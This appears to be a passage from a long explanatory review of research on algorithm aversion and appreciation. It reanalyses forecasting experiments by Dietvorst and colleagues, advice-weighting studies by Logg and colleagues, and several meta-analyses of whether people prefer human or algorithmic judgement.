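Seeing the model perform cut the share of people who bet on it from 64% to 24% in Study 1 and from 57% to 43% in Study 3b. People's own errors were larger, but seeing them made no significant difference to what people chose. In Study 4, the model also lost support when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so pride in one's own forecasts can't be the whole explanation. People were still more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves.

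The evidence is weaker for people who saw the model win. In Study 3a, participants who saw both sets of forecasts bet on the model less often than those who had not seen it perform, and a gap that large would arise by chance only 3% of the time. Seven of the participants who saw both sets had not seen the model win, and excluding them raises the figure to 11%, which researchers would not normally count as significant. In Studies 1, 3b and 4, the gap remained significant after the same exclusion. Dietvorst and colleagues ran Study 3b, an exact repeat of 3a with a larger sample, because some similar studies before 3a had given weaker results.

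Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. In Study 1, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's forecasts. Seeing the model perform significantly lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this. Seeing the human's forecasts significantly lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4, where the human was someone other than the participant.

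### How much of the drop Bayes' rule can explain

Participants expected more of the model to begin with, so a larger loss of confidence in it is not by itself a sign of bias. In Study 1, they estimated how often each forecaster came within 5 percentiles of the truth, which was the accuracy needed to earn a bonus. The last row of the table shows how often each did so in the paid round, calculated from the average bonuses.

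| Forecasts seen in practice | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 37% |
| Their own | 48% | 27% |
| The model's | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| **Actual rate** | **18%** | **14%** |

People with no experience of the task put the model's accuracy at 47%, more than twice the true figure. Suppose a Bayesian user started with that estimate and then saw 15 forecasts, of which 18% were close enough. If the user held the original belief as firmly as if it rested on about nine earlier cases, the estimate would fall to 28%, as it did in the group that saw only the model. That is a fairly reasonable prior for someone who has read a short description of a model. The fall in the group that saw both implies a firmer prior, worth about 29 cases. An unrealistically high starting estimate could therefore account for the whole drop in people's estimates of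 the model's accuracy, which were still too high afterwards.

Study 3b had similar results. Participants with no practice expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to get 17. The true figures were 6 and 2. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts expected it to get 15, and those who had seen only their own expected to get 8, so experience roughly halved both estimates. The implied priors carry as much weight as about six observed cases for the model and eight for the person. On this measure, participants learned from the model's errors and their own at nearly the same rate.

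The choice of forecaster is harder to explain, because it should depend only on which one is better. Someone who overestimates both the model and themselves, then sees both perform, has no reason to switch. Of the 90 people in Study 1 who saw both, 61 saw the model make the smaller average error. Counting hits, meaning forecasts within 5 percentiles of the correct answer, is a noisier test. If each forecaster's hits were independent, the model would score more hits than the participant in 52% of practice rounds, fewer in 29%, and the same number in 19%. Suppose a participant had no prior belief about which was better, chose whichever had more hits, and tossed a coin after a tie. They would bet on the model 62% of the time, but only 23% of the 90 people did.

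The choice to bet on themselves makes more sense for the group that saw only the model. These people had corrected their estimate of the model but not their equally inflated estimate of themselves, so they thought they were slightly better than the model (33% against 28%). But by the same reasoning, people who saw only their own errors should have moved toward the model. The gap between their two estimates was twice as wide as in the group with no practice, yet they were no more likely to bet on the model.

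People who saw both forecasters in Study 3b still thought that the model's average error was smaller than their own (6.5 ranks against 8.3) and were more confident in it (3.36 against 2.90), but 58% bet on themselves. They also overestimated the model's error by more than people with no practice, who put it at 5.1 ranks, close to the true figure of about 4.4. High initial expectations of the model can't explain why seeing accurate evidence would push the estimate further from the truth. Study 3a did not show this rise in estimated error, though.

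These comparisons use group averages, which can hide people whose beliefs did match their choices. Participants also answered the questions after choosing, so some may have adjusted their answers to justify the choice. But that would have led people who bet on themselves to rate the model lower, which makes the model's higher average rating more puzzling.

People may avoid the model partly because they treat human judgement as the default. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. People's confidence in themselves also mattered. In Study 2, some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, which made the task feel easier. They were about as confident in the model as the other participants but more confident in themselves, and they bet on the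 model less often.

### Expecting machines to be perfect

Some researchers think people expect machines to be flawless, an expectation known as the "perfect automation schema". According to *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, people who hold it treat any error as a sign that the system is fundamentally inadequate, but blame a person's error on circumstances. The unrealistically optimistic estimates in Study 3b fit this account. So does a representative survey, *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism*. Its respondents would accept fewer errors from algorithms than from human experts in at least some areas, such as hiring, where an error meant rejecting a suitable applicant.

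But people who saw the model perform in Study 3a thought it had done about as well as they expected, which suggests that disappointed hopes did not drive them away. On a scale from 1 (much worse than expected) to 5 (much better), the average rating was 2.99 among people who had seen only the model and 3.11 among people who had seen both.

In 1986, the psychologist Hillel Einhorn proposed nearly the reverse, that people know algorithms must err but believe a human could be perfect. In Study 3b, however, 795 of the 1,036 participants thought the model was more likely to be perfect than they were. In this group, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. This 8-point drop is smaller than the 14-point drop among all participants, so beliefs about perfection may explain some of the effect, but not all of it.

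People may also judge an algorithm against a target instead of against themselves. Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, describes a study in which researchers told participants that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal. The participants kept to human forecasts, although they believed that the algorithm would do better. People who do this mistakenly reject the algorithm for missing a goal that the alternative misses by more.

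### Preferring a chance of a near-perfect forecast

In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity* (2020), Dietvorst and Bharti propose that people have "diminishing sensitivity" to forecasting error, so going from a perfect forecast to one that is off by 2 bothers them more than going from an error of 10 to an error of 12. Such people will accept a larger average error in exchange for a better chance of being almost exactly right.

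Suppose a person's dissatisfaction with a forecast equals the square root of its error. An algorithm is off by 4 every time, so the person's average dissatisfaction with it is 2. A human forecaster is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half. The human's average error is larger, at 5, but the average dissatisfaction is only about 1.6. This person would prefer the human even with correct beliefs about how accurate each forecaster is.

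Dietvorst and Bharti tested the idea in nine studies with 4,820 participants. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, participants in one experiment would pay more to upgrade to a model with better odds of a perfect forecast than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings. In other experiments, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy, while the researchers varied how unpredictable the outcome was. As unpredictability rose, the algorithm became less likely to make a perfect forecast, and more people chose their own forecasts. They did so even when they recognised the algorithm was better on average, because they believed their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect.

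The later paper *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) examines the preference without comparing human and machine forecasts. It gives the example of a generator that produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with high numbers more common. The mean is 3.2, the median is 4 and the most common number is 5. Predicting 3.2 minimises the average squared error, although that number can never come up. Predicting 4 minimises the average absolute error, and predicting 5 gives the best chance of being exactly right. Across 16 studies, participants tended to predict the most likely value, kept to values that could actually occur, and preferred models designed around their own attitude to error.

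In the survey about credit scoring and recidivism, respondents' willingness to accept algorithmic errors was unrelated to their appetite for risk and showed no sign of diminishing sensitivity. However, respondents were asked about acceptable error rates rather than the size of forecasting errors, so the survey is not a close test of the theory.

Diminishing sensitivity cannot by itself justify the choices in the original experiments. The bonus in Study 1 rewarded only near-perfect forecasts, and the model made more of them than participants did. In Study 3b, the model was exactly right for 12% of states and participants for 4%. People who wanted near-perfect forecasts therefore had reason to bet on the model in both studies, unless they wrongly believed they were more likely than the model to make them. Dietvorst and Bharti's participants often did believe this in unpredictable tasks, but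 most people in Study 3b did not. The theory may therefore apply better to the MBA task, which was much less predictable than the airline task and where seeing the model perform reduced support for it more (by 40 points, against 14). However, the two tasks also differed in their participants, bonuses and amount of practice.

### Believing that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes

Participants in the original experiments thought the model was better than people at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes, but worse at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) argue in *How to overcome algorithm aversion* that this belief about learning is an important reason why people reject algorithms that err. If an algorithm cannot learn, it will keep making the same mistakes, whereas a person's mistake may help them improve.

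Seven preregistered experiments tested the idea. In one, 200 people read that either a psychologist or an algorithm had judged personality traits correctly 80% of the time. On scales from 1 to 7, they trusted the psychologist slightly more (4.99 against 4.62) and thought the psychologist much more able to learn from mistakes (5.77 against 4.48). A statistical analysis suggested that the difference in perceived ability to learn explained the difference in trust.

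In the next experiment, with 400 people, some participants saw only the 80% figure, while others saw evidence of learning, with accuracy of 60% for the first three months, 70% for the first six months and 80% for the first year. The improving record raised trust in the algorithm from 4.48 to 5.00 but did not change trust in the psychologist, which was also about 5.00. In a third experiment, 300 people chose between a psychologist with no stated record and an algorithm, and could earn a $1 bonus by choosing the more accurate one.

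| What participants read about the algorithm | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.7% |
| 80% correct | 50.5% |
| 60%, then 70%, then 80% correct | 66.3% |

The extra support for the improving algorithm may be partly rational. If the figures are running totals and the workload was steady, the algorithm must have been right 80% of the time in months four to six and 90% in the second half of the year, which would make it better than a system with a steady 80%. A later experiment avoids this problem by giving separate figures for each period. Participants read about an algorithm that chose art for an online gallery. Some were told that 65% of the works it chose had sold over two years, and others that 55% had sold two years ago, 60% last year and 65% so far this year. The improving record was never better than the steady one, but it raised preference for the algorithm from 41 to 48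 on a scale where 100 meant fully preferring the algorithm to a human curator. A Bayesian user could still prefer the improving algorithm if they expected the trend to continue.

The software's label also affected whether people relied on it. Participants could estimate the quality of an artwork themselves or leave it to software, with no information about the software's accuracy. 43.6% chose the software when it was called an "algorithm", and 66.7% did when it was called a "machine learning algorithm". A company could therefore gain users by changing a label, whether or not its system deserves more reliance.

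These results support the claim that people think algorithms learn less than humans do, but they don't show that this belief caused the original effect. Reich and colleagues described records to participants, who never watched the algorithm make a mistake. Telling people that the algorithm failed 20% of the time made more of them choose it. One possible reason is that the figure was better than they expected, whereas participants in the MBA experiment saw a worse result than they expected (18% rather than 47%). *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes "softer" forms of aversion, in which people prefer humans in the abstract without clear evidence about which performs better. The people who read nothing about the algorithm's record showed this softer form, which a good record can counter. In the original experiments, by contrast, most of the people who saw both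 forecasters had already seen evidence that the model was better.

The belief that people learn from their mistakes was also not a good reason to bet on a human forecaster in those experiments, because forecasters got no feedback during the paid rounds.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) later tested whether people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts a little. Participants forecast high school students' percentile scores on a maths test. The researchers told them that the algorithm was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

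In the first study, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share was 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule the model on 10 of the 20 students. The second study, with 816 people, varied how far participants could move the forecasts.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
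|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

People wanted some control over the forecasts but hardly cared how much. An adjustment of 2 percentiles makes little difference to a forecast that is typically off by 17.5, so its appeal can't come from a real improvement in accuracy.

The third study, with 818 people, tested whether the effect persists after feedback. Participants made ten forecasts using an assigned method, learned their average error, and then chose a method for ten more. In every group, more than 80% chose to use the model in some way. Among people who had been able to adjust its forecasts in the first round, 30% chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been required to do so. However, the second group had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not seen their own errors.

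The cost in accuracy depends on how much freedom people have. These were the average errors in the second round:

| Method chosen | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

People chose these methods themselves, so better forecasters may have preferred some of them. In the first round, when the researchers assigned the methods at random, free adjustment also gave significantly larger errors than the unchanged model, while limited adjustment did not. Small adjustments therefore added little or no error. Free adjustment added about 2 percentiles of error but was still much more accurate than ignoring the model.

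Letting people adjust forecasts also makes them more willing to use a human adviser's, so the effect may have little to do with algorithms in particular. In a further experiment with 2,014 people, the option to adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the model's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another participant's from 21% to 41%. The stated average error was 17.5 percentiles for both sources, and participants had no chance to watch either perform. Under these conditions, people were more willing to use the algorithm than the person.

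A tight limit on adjustments increases reliance in every case, including those where the model is wrong. This is harmless if the user knows nothing relevant that the model lacks. But a teacher who knows that a student was ill on the day of the test may have good reason to move the forecast by 30 percentiles, and a limit of 10 percentiles would prevent that. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments can improve accuracy when forecasters know something important that the algorithm does not.

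### Replications and newer AI systems

Direct replications of the original result are scarce. Study 3b successfully replicated Study 3a, but the same researchers ran both. The two reanalyses reproduced the published figures for Studies 1 and 3b, so a calculation error is unlikely, but they used the original data and cannot show whether new participants would behave the same way. *Selecting a study for replication*, which comes from a course where students prepare to repeat Study 3b, names only one existing replication, by Jung and Seiter (2021). By February 2023, Google Scholar listed 1,359 works that cited the original paper.

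In other experiments, people did not always give up on an algorithm after seeing it err. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, cite work by Dijkstra (1999) in which people still preferred an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Reich and colleagues cite an experiment by Berger and colleagues (2021) on forecasting calls to a call centre, in which people relied more on an algorithm after seeing its errors get smaller over successive trials.

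The forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues all used fixed formulas that turned a handful of facts into a number, rather than current AI systems. Almost every forecast was visibly wrong by some amount, whereas a chatbot that answers factual questions is often exactly right and occasionally far wrong. If Dietvorst and Bharti are right about diminishing sensitivity, people should tolerate the chatbot's pattern more easily than a steady run of moderate errors, perhaps too easily. The experiment by Biswas and colleagues is closer to how people use AI now, and its participants on average underreacted to what they saw.

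## Advice-taking experiments and meta-analyses: when people prefer algorithms

People who have not yet seen an algorithm perform often give its advice more weight than a person's. Logg and colleagues called this tendency "algorithm appreciation". In a series of experiments, they gave participants the same number as advice, labeled as coming from either an algorithm or other people. Because the advice was identical, any difference in weight came from what participants inferred from the label.

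### Identical advice under two labels

In the first experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph. The advice was always 163 pounds, the average of 415 earlier estimates, and the true weight was 164. Some participants read that 163 was the average estimate of people in a past experiment. Others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, because averaging is a simple algorithm. Participants then estimated again, and those whose final answers were accurate entered a raffle for $10.

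Two more experiments used less objective questions. In one, 215 people saw how ten songs had ranked in earlier weeks on a music chart and predicted their next ranks. In the other, 286 people read a description of a man or a woman, saw a photograph of a possible date, and predicted how attractive and funny the first person would find the second and how much the two would enjoy dinner together. The advice was again an average of earlier participants' answers.

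The table gives the mean weight on advice in these experiments and in two others that used the same method.

| What participants estimated | Who gave the human advice | Weight, "algorithm" | Weight, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight (202 people) | Average of past participants | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Song rankings (215) | Average of 275 participants | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction (286) | 48 people | 0.38 | 0.26 |
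| A man's weight, repeated (102) | One other participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| A person's age (671) | One randomly chosen participant | 0.34 | 0.24 |

Labeling advice as coming from an algorithm raised the weight people gave it by 10 to 16 percentage points in each experiment, even when the question was about romantic attraction. The label also made people more confident in their answers. In the first experiment, participants' rating of the chance that their estimate was within 10 pounds of the truth rose after the advice by 8.6 points in the algorithm group and 4.5 points in the other group. People who were better with numbers gave the algorithm more weight, and older participants gave it as much as younger ones.

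People also preferred the algorithm when they were offered two advisers rather than just one. When the researchers repeated the photograph task, they let a third group choose between advice from an algorithm and advice from another participant, and 39 of the 52 people chose the algorithm.

These results surprised other researchers. Logg and colleagues showed the materials of the matchmaking experiment to 119 academics, mostly recruited through a mailing list for judgement and decision-making researchers, and offered a bonus for accurate predictions. On average, the academics expected participants to give human advice 14 points more weight than algorithmic advice, but participants had given algorithmic advice more weight. Logg and colleagues point out that other papers often cite Dietvorst and colleagues' paper as showing a general dislike of algorithms, although that paper's finding was about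 people who had seen an algorithm err.

In the age experiment, participants relied more on the algorithm than on the person, but by much less than the algorithm's advantage justified. They knew that the human advice came from one person picked at random from a pool of 314 and that the algorithm used all 314 estimates. The best weight on one random person's estimate is about 0.5. If the algorithm averages the whole pool, the participant's own estimate is just one of 315, so the best weight on the algorithm is 314/315, or almost 1. The actual weights fell short of these ideals by 0.26 for the person and 0.66 for the algorithm. However, some participants may not have known how the algorithm combined the estimates.

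People may also underestimate how much averaging improves accuracy. In the first experiment, participants gave the average of a large group a weight of 0.30. When the researchers repeated the task with a single participant's estimate as the advice, the weight was 0.35, although the two samples came from different populations. If people see little difference between one stranger's estimate and the average of hundreds, calling that average an algorithm's output may simply bring their reliance closer to what its accuracy justifies.

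Logg and colleagues also asked 226 people what an algorithm is. The most common answer (42%) described mathematics, an equation or a calculation, and another 26% described a step-by-step procedure. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to something they think of as a calculation, which may differ from how they respond to a chatbot.

### When people prefer the algorithm less

The preference for algorithms shrank when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. Logg and colleagues used the airline-passenger task from Dietvorst and colleagues but did not show participants how the model had performed. They asked 403 people whether an algorithm's estimate or a human's should determine their bonus. When the human estimate was another participant's, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own.

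Participants' confidence in the algorithm was almost the same in the two groups (3.80 and 3.72), but they were more confident in their own estimate (2.86) than in a stranger's (2.53). The lower support for the algorithm therefore seems to come from people's greater confidence in themselves, not from less confidence in the algorithm. They had this greater confidence before they made any estimate or saw the facts they would base it on.

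The final experiment compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national security professionals. Both groups estimated the weight of the man in the photograph and the probability of three events: that the carmaker Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or European Union country would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016, and that the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. For the three events, the advice came from a forecasting tournament and was labelled as coming from either the tournament's forecasters or an algorithm.

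The public again gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, less than the 0.3 typical in such experiments, and this reduced their accuracy. The public forecast better than the professionals when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, and about equally well when it was labeled as coming from a person.

Someone with inside knowledge should give less weight to advice, so heavy discounting is not always a mistake. But when both groups discounted the human advice, these professionals were no more accurate than the public, which suggests they lacked useful inside knowledge. The groups also differed in ways other than expertise. The professionals were older, and 67 of the 70 were men. They reported forecasting at work more often than the public did, but averaged only 3.7 on a scale from 1 ("barely ever") to 7 ("multiple times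 a day").

The size of the loss is also uncertain, because it depends on only three events. The researchers scored forecasts with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla and 0.42 on the United Kingdom, but 1.55 on the sanctions, because it gave them a 12% chance and they came on 29 December. Someone who copied the advice every time would have averaged 0.68, worse than the 0.5 from answering 50% every time. If the sanctions had come three days later, copying the advice would have averaged 0.18. The experiment is good evidence that these professionals discounted advice heavily, but weaker evidence about how much such discounting usually reduces accuracy.

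### Harder questions and bad advice

People also rely more on algorithms when a question is hard. Bogert and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 1,500 participants, who counted the people in easy and hard photographs and received advice from an algorithm or from a crowd of 5,000. In the first two experiments, the advice was always correct.

In the first experiment, each participant saw advice from only one source. On easy photographs, people gave the algorithm's advice about 11 points more weight than the crowd's. On hard photographs, they gave the crowd's advice 13 points more weight than on easy ones, and the algorithm's about 17 points more. Difficulty therefore made people rely much more on advice from either source and slightly increased their preference for the algorithm.

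In the second experiment, 514 people received advice from both sources, five times each. The preference for the algorithm was weaker, about 7 points overall. Nearly all of the preference came from the hard photographs. On easy ones it was under 3 points, which could easily be chance. In every experiment, people who were better at the task favoured the algorithm no more than others did.

Algorithmic advice also seems to have affected how participants worked. In the first experiment, the two groups were equally confident and equally quick on the first photograph, before they received any advice. On later photographs, the algorithm group was more confident in its initial guesses and spent less time on them. The differences were small, but they could be an early sign that people put in less effort because they expect good advice.

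In the third experiment, half of the advice was bad, giving twice the true number. This reduced the weight participants put on the crowd's advice by about 11 points and on the algorithm's by more than 14, so they penalised the algorithm slightly more. But the algorithm had started from a higher weight, and the regression estimates suggest that its bad advice still got about 6 points more weight than the crowd's on easy photographs.

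A 14-point fall in the weight people give to advice protects them little when the advice is this bad. Suppose a photograph shows 100 people, and a participant who first guesses 80 gives good advice a weight of 0.40 and bad advice a weight of 0.26. Good advice of 100 moves their answer to 88. Bad advice of 200 moves it to 111, nearly four times as far, because the bad advice is much further from their first guess.

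This penalty also differs from the loss of support that Dietvorst and colleagues observed after errors. Participants in the photograph task answered, saw the advice and answered again, so they judged each recommendation on its own and could recognize bad advice only by checking it against the photograph. In the forecasting experiments, people saw the correct answers and then decided whether to use the algorithm for new cases.

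### How appreciation and aversion can both occur

The two sets of results are consistent if label experiments measure people's prior beliefs about an adviser and forecasting experiments measure how people respond after seeing evidence of its performance. In the MBA experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, most participants bet on the model unless they had seen it perform. Logg and colleagues see no contradiction for this reason, and argue that prior beliefs matter in their own right because many real forecasts take years to resolve.

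Showing people outcomes does not always turn them against algorithms. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) measured how much weight people gave to advice when they also saw outcomes. Participants played managers of a flood-protection organisation who forecast a river's water level ten times and lost money for each centimetre of error. Each time, they made an estimate, saw a forecast labelled as coming from an algorithm or an expert, revised their estimate, and then learned the true level. The first forecast they were shown was very bad, and following it cost them 30% of their starting funds. The other nine were good.

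The bad forecast did not reduce participants' reliance on the algorithm more than their reliance on the expert. Between the first and second rounds, the change in the weight participants gave the advice differed by less than 0.01 between the two groups. Between the second and tenth rounds, the weight on the algorithm rose by 0.28 more than the weight on the expert, or by 0.32 after adjusting for participants' initial expectations.

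The experiment had only 87 usable participants, so these estimates are imprecise. The standard error of the first comparison was 0.137, so the data can't rule out an extra fall of about a quarter of a point for the algorithm. The second result was statistically significant only after the adjustment. Participants also saw each adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, so they may have realized that the first forecast was unusual. A Bayesian would learn much less from one failure after seeing a long record. The experiment therefore can't show how the same failure would have changed reliance on an adviser whose record wasn't displayed.

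People's preference for an algorithm also depends on whether the alternative is their own judgment or another person's. The airline task tested this directly, and support for the algorithm dropped from 88% to 66% when the alternative was the participant's own judgment, but the participants had seen no outcomes. Overconfidence in their own judgment may therefore lower people's initial support for an algorithm, but Study 4 by Dietvorst and colleagues showed that it can't fully explain the loss of support after errors.

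Even when people choose between an algorithm and another person, rather than their own judgment, the way that person is described can reverse the result. Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, noticed that studies reporting aversion often compared the algorithm with a physician or a financial expert, whereas studies reporting appreciation usually compared it with other participants. They tested whether this difference explained the conflicting results by changing only the descriptions of the advisers. The advice was always the participant's own first answer plus or minus a random number between 6 and 9, so neither adviser was better.

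In the first experiment, the advisers were an AI system and another online worker, both of which had supposedly scored higher than most participants in an earlier study. People gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.57 and the worker's 0.45. In the second experiment, the advisers were a group of experienced experts and an algorithm built from several online workers' answers. People gave the experts' advice a weight of 0.58 and the algorithm's 0.45.

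A third experiment compared six descriptions.

| Description of the adviser | Weight on advice |
|---|---|
| A group of experts | 0.69 |
| An AI that beat most participants | 0.61 |
| A computer | 0.56 |
| An algorithm built from workers' answers | 0.51 |
| A randomly picked person | 0.44 |
| A worker who beat most participants | 0.41 |

A researcher would report appreciation after comparing the AI with the worker, but aversion after comparing the algorithm with the experts. Across all six descriptions, the average weight on advice was 0.56 for machines and 0.52 for humans, a difference that could be due to chance. The weights varied more among the human descriptions than among the machine ones, so a study's choice of human may affect its result more than its choice of algorithm.

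Ratings of each adviser's competence accounted for the differences in the first two experiments. Bailey and colleagues similarly found that, of the features they examined, only information suggesting the quality of the advice independently predicted how much weight people gave it. However, Hou and Jung excluded many participants for inattention or implausible answers. They kept 47 of 120 in the first experiment, 36 of 120 in the second and 129 of 408 in the third, so the direction of their results is more reliable than the exact weights.

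Some of the conflict may also arise because weighting advice is different from choosing a forecaster. In the first experiment by Logg and colleagues, participants gave the algorithm an average weight of 0.45. If errors are independent, this is the best weight for someone who thinks they are slightly more accurate than the algorithm, whose error variance would be about 1.2 times theirs. Such a person would show appreciation in an experiment that compares this weight with the 0.30 given to human advice, but would reject the algorithm in an experiment where they choose between its forecast and their own.

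Harvey and De Baets tested the effect of the measure by replacing advice-taking with choice in a time-series task, and their results no longer conflicted with those of earlier choice studies. This suggests that the flood experiment showed no aversion because it used a time series and measured weight on advice, a combination in which earlier studies had found that people favour algorithms.

Researchers have tested each explanation at least once. Dietvorst and colleagues varied whether people saw outcomes, Logg and colleagues varied whether the alternative to the algorithm was the participant's own judgment, Hou and Jung varied how competent the alternative sounded, and Harvey and De Baets changed the measure. None of these experiments varied all four factors together, so it is still unclear how much of the disagreement each factor explains, or whether an algorithm's errors matter more when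 the alternative is an expert.

### What the meta-analyses found

Several meta-analyses have pooled the results of many studies to test whether people prefer humans or AI overall. They usually express the preference as Cohen's d, which is the difference between the average responses to AI and to humans, divided by the standard deviation of the responses. Here, a positive d means people favoured the AI.

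*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) analyses 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people favour AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and that the decision doesn't need to be tailored to an individual's circumstances. The average effect was d = 0.27 when both conditions were met and d = −0.50 otherwise, with positive values favouring AI. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to the AI would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to the human about 58% of the time when both conditions are met and 36% of the time otherwise.

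MIT Sloan's summary of the research gives predicting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting as examples of the first kind. A separate group of coders, rather than the participants in the original studies, rated each context for capability and personalisation. The result therefore shows that preferences follow what people in general think AI can do, but not that each participant's own belief determined their preference.

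The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives the results for each combination with eight outliers removed. The last column shows the range that should contain the true effects of about 80% of similar new studies.

| How coders rated the context | Effects | Average d | Expected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, no need to personalise | 106 | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| AI more capable, need to personalise | 27 | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
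| AI less capable, need to personalise | 181 | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| AI less capable, no need to personalise | 92 | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

Three of the four ranges include zero, and even in the contexts most favourable to AI, some studies should find that people prefer humans. About three quarters of the effects come from contexts where the theory predicts aversion, so an overall average would largely reflect which questions researchers chose to study. The supplement also reports versions that replace capability, personalisation or both with how analytical or emotional a task is, but none of them significantly predicted when people would favour AI.

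*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) examines 440 effects from 76,142 participants and reports an average d of −0.21, favouring humans over AI. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen response to the human would be more favourable than one to the AI about 56% of the time. Results vary so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from strong aversion to AI (d = −1.20) to strong appreciation (d = 0.78).

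The average depends largely on whether the AI is compared with an expert. The mean effect was −0.27 against human experts and 0.01 against non-experts, which indicates no preference. Four fifths of the effects came from comparisons with experts, so the overall average mostly measures whether people prefer experts to AI. This matches what Hou and Jung found by changing descriptions.

Aversion also declined over time, from an average of −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 to −0.12 in those published from 2020 onwards. Judgements of competence or performance rose from −0.31 to 0.02, while feelings about AI and behavioural responses were still slightly negative in the later period, at −0.17 and −0.19. People may therefore have stopped thinking of AI as less competent before they became equally comfortable using it. However, the two periods cover different studies, with different tasks and systems,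 so the trend does not show that any particular group changed its mind. The latest studies in the analysis date from 2023, so it is a poor guide to how people respond to the much stronger systems released since.

The two large meta-analyses both find less favourable responses to AI when the same participants judge both the AI and the human. Their results for robots conflict. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, people favoured physical robots more than disembodied algorithms, whereas in *Not all AI is created equal*, robots drew the most negative responses, with an average effect of −0.83. That average is based on only 13 effects, and robots in settings as different as restaurants and operating theatres may have little in common.

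Preferences also differ depending on whether people must act on the advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separates bystanders, who only evaluate AI or human output, from decision-makers, who choose whether to accept a recommendation. Bystanders showed no significant preference, while decision-makers generally preferred humans. For example, people rated health plans from an AI as highly as those from humans, but were more willing to adopt the human ones. Decision-makers' preference for humans was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance.

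This could explain why algorithm appreciation appeared so readily in the experiments by Logg and colleagues. Their participants did act on the advice, but they were guessing things like a stranger's weight or a song's chart position, and the most they could lose by a mistake was a small bonus or a chance in a raffle. The result may not carry over to someone deciding on their own medical treatment.

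### What the averages can show

These averages measure preferences, and most are of little help in judging whether those preferences are mistaken. Algorithm aversion, as defined earlier, requires an algorithm at least as accurate as the human. In the data behind *Not all AI is created equal*, 275 of the 440 effects had no information about how well the AI performed relative to the human, and the AI was better in only 35. The average effect was −0.11 when the AI was better, too small to distinguish from zero, and −0.53 when it was worse, so people were more favourable to AI when it outperformed the human.

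The averages also come mostly from what people said. Only 67 of the 440 effects measured actual behaviour, 52 came from studies that gave participants a material reason to answer truthfully or well, and 21 came from field settings. The paper concludes that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic, but the difference between behaviour (mean −0.14) and other outcomes (−0.23) could be chance, and field studies were no less negative than the rest (−0.25 against −0.21). In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, people favoured AI more in their attitudes than in their behaviour. It is therefore unclear whether people favour AI more in what they say or in what they do, which makes it hard to predict reliance from a survey.

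Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 effects from 32 experiments that tried to reduce algorithm aversion. The average improvement was 0.23 standard deviations. Changing the setting in which people encountered the algorithm worked best, with an average improvement of 0.55 standard deviations. They recommend further tests of measures such as telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, or presenting the task as more objective.

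A remedy of this kind, such as telling people that thousands of others found an algorithm useful, can increase reliance without helping people judge when the advice is right. If the algorithm is right in 60% of cases and its users are right in 80%, relying on it more would make their decisions worse. If the figures were reversed, it would make them better. A designer would therefore need to know how accurate the algorithm and its users are, as well as how much the remedy reduces aversion on average.

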